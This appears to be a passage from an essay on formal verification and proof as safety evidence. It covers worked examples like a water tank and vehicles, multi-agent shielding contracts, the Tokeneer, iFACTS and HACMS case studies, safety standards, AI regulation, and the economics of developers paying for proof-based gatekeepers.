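Dickson argued that nobody can model a human body or a society closely enough for a proof. Engineers can't even calculate a tyre's grip on a wet road from the laws of physics alone, so they use different approximations for different purposes and fit them to measurements. People are harder to model because they also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe test miles may be weak evidence that a self-driving car will stay safe if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

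Ammann replied that a model can be imprecise as long as it is true. In refinement calculus terms, the real system must refine the model. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second. The model allows the driver in front to brake at any moment, slowing by at most 8 metres a second every second. The automated car behind reacts within half a second and then slows by at least 6. The front car needs at least 56 metres to stop and the car behind needs at most 90, so a gap of 34 metres is always enough, and nobody has to predict when or why the driver in front will brake.

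However, the model assumes that no other car cuts in. If it allowed another car to swerve into the gap at any moment, no gap would be safe and the automated car could never drive. Chatbots are even harder to prove safe, because a reader's possible responses have no physical limit like the one on how hard a car can brake.

A proof may still put an upper bound on the probability of a danger that the model cannot rule out. If nobody knows the exact probabilities, the verifier has to use the worst possible values. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both miss at most once in a million times, but if nobody knows how the failures are related, the bound on both missing is still one in 1,000, since fog might blind both sensors at once.

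Such bounds weaken over a long task, as the tank's bound did over a year. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a controller for each stage of a task, proves a bound on each controller's chance of success, and combines these into a bound for the whole task.

The remaining reply is to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a safe backup when the model fails, as Ammann proposed for the tank. Whether this works depends on how quickly the monitor detects the failure. Suppose the tank holds 25 cubic metres when a main bursts, and it starts losing 20 cubic metres an hour. It reaches the fire reserve of 10 cubic metres in 45 minutes, so a monitor that checks once an hour may be too late. If the monitor checks every six minutes, the tank loses at most 2 cubic metres before the monitor can shut a valve.

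The tank also has the advantage that shutting a valve is safe, at least for a while. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup controller must be able to fly and land. If an AI system helps someone release a virus, no backup can recall it.

Proof already works for some physical systems, mostly where engineers know the surroundings well or can control them. Each proof still depends on assumptions that someone has to check by other means:

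| System | Property | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Train-control software on Paris line 14 | The code follows its specification | The brakes, sensors and computers work as specified |
| Networks that advise aircraft | The advice is acceptable for given ranges of inputs | The measurements are accurate |
| Controller for a small drone | The drone reaches a stable state | A small neural network describes the drone's motion accurately |
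| Traffic network with 1,000 variables | Traffic never reaches an unsafe level | The system is monotone and the simulator is accurate |

### Acting among other agents

The tank's model assumes that the town uses at most 6 cubic metres of water an hour. Suppose a factory in the town starts using its own verified AI system to decide when to draw water, and the system's specification covers only the factory. The system may draw 3 cubic metres in an hour when everyone else uses 5, which brings the total to 8. The tank's proof then no longer applies, although nobody has changed the tank or its controller.

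This resembles interference in the Owicki-Gries method, because a step by one system has made an assumption in another system's proof false. The analogy is loose because Owicki and Gries could read the code of every process, while people who run an AI system usually can't see how other companies' agents work, and those agents may change as they learn.

Jones's rely and guarantee conditions suggest a remedy. The factory could guarantee to draw at most 1 cubic metre an hour, and the tank's proof could rely on that and on everyone else using at most 5. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for physical systems with learned parts, because an accurate model of the whole system is generally too complex to build and verify.

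*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the idea to several AI agents that learn together. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The agents could be two robots at a narrow door, where 1 means going through. If each robot's shield has to ensure safety whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever go through. If the second robot is guaranteed to wait, the first may go through.

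The promises can depend on each other, but "I will keep my promise if you keep yours" is also true when both sides break their promises. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the promises together and accept a set only if the shields preserve every promise in it at every step. The agents then learn which accepted set gives the best results. The method assumes that the agents cooperate, that each one runs its shield, and that a finite model describes their surroundings accurately enough.

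*ScenicProver* (2025) handles contracts that hold only with some probability. A run of the system satisfies such a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so a contract might hold in 99.9% of runs mainly because its assumption is usually false. Anyone who relies on that figure also needs to know how often the assumption holds.

An AI agent on the open internet will meet agents whose owners have made no promises about how they will behave. Its proof therefore can't assume good behaviour and has to cover anything those agents are able to do, which in the door example means that both robots wait.

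## Who has reason to pay for proof

A shield or gatekeeper protects other people only if the AI system's owner pays for it and puts up with having some plans rejected. Companies and government agencies faced a similar choice about formal methods, and some did not buy them again even after they had worked.

### Tokeneer: praise but no orders

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to know whether a supplier could, at a reasonable cost, meet the higher levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of products. It asked Praxis to rebuild part of Tokeneer, an experimental system that guards a secure room. The software unlocks the door if a visitor's fingerprint matches their smart card and they have permission to enter. Praxis specified the software in Z, refined the specification into a design, wrote the code in SPARK and proved some of its security properties.

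*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three part-time staff did the job, at an overall rate of 38 lines of core code a day. Independent testers simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and found nothing wrong with the core code, only two omissions from the user manual. Praxis also trained two NSA interns to extend the system. But according to Jones and Thomas, the project did not lead to sales of the SPARK tools or to more work from the agency.

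In 2008 the NSA let anyone download the specification, code and proofs. *NSA Posts Secrets to Writing Secure Code* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2008) quotes Hoare calling the project "a milestone". Spinellis examined a small part of the code in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) and was not impressed. By 2011 outsiders had found five defects in the core. Barnes, in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (2011), classes three of them as potential security holes. Newer tools would have caught one of the three, and proving the remaining security properties would have caught another.

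Barnes adds that the most significant errors were in the supporting software, which the same engineers had written without formal methods. Because the same engineers wrote both parts, this comparison avoids one weakness of the CDIS figures, where the best developers had written the formally designed modules. It is still imperfect, because Tokeneer's supporting software did a different job from its core.

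The NSA had paid for a demonstration, and no product or certificate depended on the result. That is a likelier reason for the lack of orders than the five defects, since nobody knew about them when the agency was praising the work. Barnes considers tools more important, because a company that must maintain a system for 20 years needs tools that will be supported for that long. That explains less here, since Praxis itself sold SPARK. Other customers did eventually adopt the tools, including NVIDIA, which now uses SPARK to prove some of its critical software correct.

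### iFACTS: a client afraid of its regulator

Britain's air-traffic control company, NATS, did come back to Praxis's successor, Altran, for a much larger system. iFACTS predicts the paths of aircraft and warns controllers in southern England about possible conflicts. Chapman, in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, gives its size:

- The Z specification would fill more than 4,000 printed pages. Altran trained 57 engineers to read Z, as well as some of NATS's own controllers, who had to review it.
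- The code has about 250,000 declarations and statements, and up to 130 people worked on it at four sites.
- The tools generated 152,927 proof obligations and proved 98.76% of them automatically. People had to review 200.

That is more than five times as many proof obligations as on Paris line 14, but the property proved is weaker. The proofs rule out errors such as division by zero and numbers too large to store, but they do not show that the code follows its Z specification. The system went into full operation in December 2011.

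NATS ordered the system despite worrying that its regulator, once it had seen formal proofs, might always require them. Such a worry can be rational. Suppose that proof adds £2 million to the cost of a large project and later saves £3 million, so the operator gains £1 million. If the regulator then insists on proof for four smaller projects, where it costs £2 million and saves £500,000 each time, the operator loses £6 million on those. An operator who can get the same licence with weaker evidence therefore has a reason not to show the regulator anything better.

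### Early costs and other people's losses

Jones and Thomas found customers hard to convince, partly because a formal project needs so much work before anyone sees a benefit. Requirements, specification and design took 37% of the effort on Tokeneer. Managers who judge progress by the amount of code would have seen little progress during that time. The savings come later, in testing and maintenance, and may go to another department or to the customer.

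Praxis dealt with this on some projects by offering a free warranty. Because both sides had agreed on a formal specification, they could tell a fault, which Praxis would repair, from a change of mind, which the client would pay for. A supplier that has to fix its own bugs for free has a good reason to prevent them. Matthews, describing Altran's experience, calls the warranties a hidden commercial benefit of SPARK because they set the company apart from its competitors.

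Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) observe in *The HACMS program* that society has not traditionally held software developers responsible for flaws in their code. They argue that if it did in certain industries, verification might become a very good investment. Carmakers already pay for some software flaws. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway and disabled its transmission, and the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

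Free software also has a free-rider problem. Verifying OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would benefit everyone who relies on it, but most of the cost would fall on its maintainers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes this problem and adds that organisations may not adopt verified code even when someone else has paid for it. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified alternative for one of OpenSSL's main functions. Few people use it, partly because other programs would need rewriting to work with it.

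Companies that run their own software bear more of the cost of its bugs, and some of them have adopted formal methods without a regulator's encouragement. Amazon's cloud business is so large that a one-in-a-million event happens every second, and its engineers turned to model checking after testing failed to find subtle design errors. One engineer introduced the technique to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" to avoid putting them off with the words "formal methods". Facebook built Infer, a tool that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes and blocks certain kinds of bugs. Fisher and colleagues point out that Infer achieves this speed by proving only fairly weak properties.

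### Standards that count proof as evidence

A supplier of trains or aircraft has to convince an outside body that the product is safe before anyone may use it. The value of a proof therefore depends partly on whether that body will accept it.

| Field | Standard | What it contains on formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| European railways | EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023 | A strong recommendation for the most critical software |
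| Industrial control systems | IEC 61508 | A recommendation at the strictest level |
| Aircraft | DO-178C, with its supplement DO-333 | Permission to use proof in place of some tests |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | A recommendation at the two strictest of four levels |
| British defence | Defence Standard 00-55, in its 1991 and 1997 versions | A requirement for safety-critical software |

Under the railway standard EN 50128, a supplier who uses a different technique from those "highly recommended" has to justify the choice, according to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*. The standard's successor is EN 50716, whose Norwegian edition is NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023). *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) credits the work of fitting formal models to these standards with encouraging their use in safety-critical railway systems around the world.

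Under IEC 61508, the most critical functions in continuous use may fail at most once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Nobody can test a product for that long, so suppliers need other evidence. Even so, IEC 61508 does not require formal methods, and the car standard does not enforce them either, as Huisman, Gurov and Malkis note in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*.

Aviation shows how much certification rules can affect whether proof is worth paying for. Under the older standard, DO-178B, developers complained that they could hardly get credit for a proof. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes one complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating such a project. A company that proved something about its software might still have had to run all the usual tests, making the proof an extra expense. The later supplement DO-333 allows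 proof to meet a few of the certification objectives or to be the main evidence for many of them. Airbus and Dassault Aviation have since replaced some of their testing with proof. NASA's *DO 333 case studies* works through three examples on a flight guidance system to help companies and certifiers.

Regulatory credit for formal proof removes only one obstacle to its use. In *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which covered 31 people in US aerospace, the need for training was a major theme. Even in railways, formal methods have not become general practice, according to *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*.

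Britain went furthest by making formal methods compulsory. When the Ministry of Defence published its draft standard in 1989, several defence companies tried to have it withdrawn. The ministry went ahead and applied the rule to SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters land on ships. According to Praxis' *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (2005), Praxis delivered SHOLIS in 1997 with 0.22 defects per thousand lines, compared with 0.75 for CDIS five years earlier. But a later issue of the defence standard instead recommended civil standards such as IEC 61508, which do not require formal methods.

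### HACMS: software that expert attackers could not break

These safety standards were developed mainly with accidents in mind. Attackers strengthen the case for proof because they look for the rare errors that, as Hoare argued in 1996, ordinary users hardly ever encounter.

HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether verified software could keep attackers out of vehicles. It first gave professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle and all its source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every one. On a small quadcopter, they could take over the controls in flight and crash the legitimate operator's computer.

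Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 16 months, writing some 80,000 lines of code in languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that the software would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The hackers had another six weeks and full access to the code and documents, but could not break in.

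In the next, harder test, the researchers added an ordinary Linux system running a camera application and relied on the verified seL4 kernel to separate it from the flight controls. The hackers started inside the Linux system with full administrator rights. During one flight they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to break out of the Linux system on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

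This is much stronger evidence than a low defect count from ordinary testing, because the testers were experts who knew the whole design and were trying to cause failures. But the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the vehicle, and the proofs do not prevent radio jamming. The researchers also changed the design, the programming languages and the operating system at the same time, so the result cannot be attributed to proof alone.

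DARPA paid for this work. It hoped military buyers would start to require proofs, which would lead suppliers to learn the skills and then use them for civilian products such as pacemakers. That has happened only to a limited extent. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes seL4 as still confined to a few safety-critical uses.

The same article argues that AI makes proof more valuable. Attackers already use AI agents for espionage and to find exploitable bugs. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, and proof can rule them out. Ammann also cites AI's growing skill at hacking as a reason for ARIA to start with cybersecurity. The article estimated that a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years to verify even if AI made the work ten times faster. For narrow properties such as freedom from crashes, that estimate now looks far too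 high, but proofs that take less work do not make organisations replace software that already works.

### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and achieve a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not require formal proof. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

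Formal methods could still come into use through technical standards, as they did in railways. Providers who follow an approved European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but the Act doesn't require providers to use it.

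California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them choose their methods. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 relied on testing what models can do and adding safeguards as models become more dangerous. None required a formal proof for release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the leading AI developers. The main measures are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. None of these requires a formal proof. An evaluator could accept a proof as evidence, but a developer would have no particular reason to supply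 one.

ARIA no longer counts on international agreement about gatekeepers, and Ammann remarks that a proof's value is limited by how many parties are willing to act on it. A regulator might also have to check a developer's proof without seeing the developer's secrets, and how to do that still needs research.

### Competition between AI developers

Suppose two companies sell similar AI agents, and one of them adds a gatekeeper. Its agent reaches the market three months later and refuses some useful tasks. Customers notice both drawbacks immediately, but they cannot see the accidents that the gatekeeper prevents, many of which would have hurt people other than the customers. If they switch to the competitor's agent, the careful company loses money and the public is hardly any safer.

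Fisher and colleagues similarly expected full proofs of correctness for ordinary software to stay too expensive in markets where speed matters most, unless regulation, liability or insurance required them.

A rough calculation shows how those conditions could change. Suppose an attack on a product would do £10 million of damage and a proof costing £500,000 would prevent it. The table gives the time the proof takes to pay for itself:

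| Chance of an attack each year | Company pays 10% of the damage | Company pays all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 6 months |

If AI cuts the cost of the proof to £50,000, all four times fall to a tenth of their length. More capable attackers, stricter liability and cheaper proof would each shorten these times, and all three could happen together.

Liability is becoming stricter in Europe. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defect will not have to show that the maker was careless. A maker could offer a proof as evidence that its product lacked the defect, but the proof would help only if it covered the property in dispute.

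Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A company with £100 billion of assets that causes £1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, however much it owes. Regulation avoids this problem because it can apply before any harm occurs and can bind every competitor at once. But a regulator needs a property that it can define and check. It could require proof that software keeps different customers' data apart, whereas a rule requiring proof that an AI agent will do no serious harm would leave developers without a specification to prove their software meets.

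Making proofs easier to produce removes only part of the competitive disadvantage. It could shorten the three-month delay to days, but the gatekeeper would still block safe tasks that can't be proved safe using its world model. This may only waste a little electricity when an agent plans the pumping for a water tank, but it could rule out much of what customers are paying for in a general-purpose agent on the internet.

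AI developers have begun to pay for proofs voluntarily. Anthropic worked on the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind worked on the Signal proof. Most of the benefit goes to other people, but both companies get to demonstrate what their models can do, which partly solves the free-rider problem. However, neither project required a developer to delay a model or restrict what the model may do, so the projects are weak evidence that a developer would accept a gatekeeper if its competitors didn't have one.
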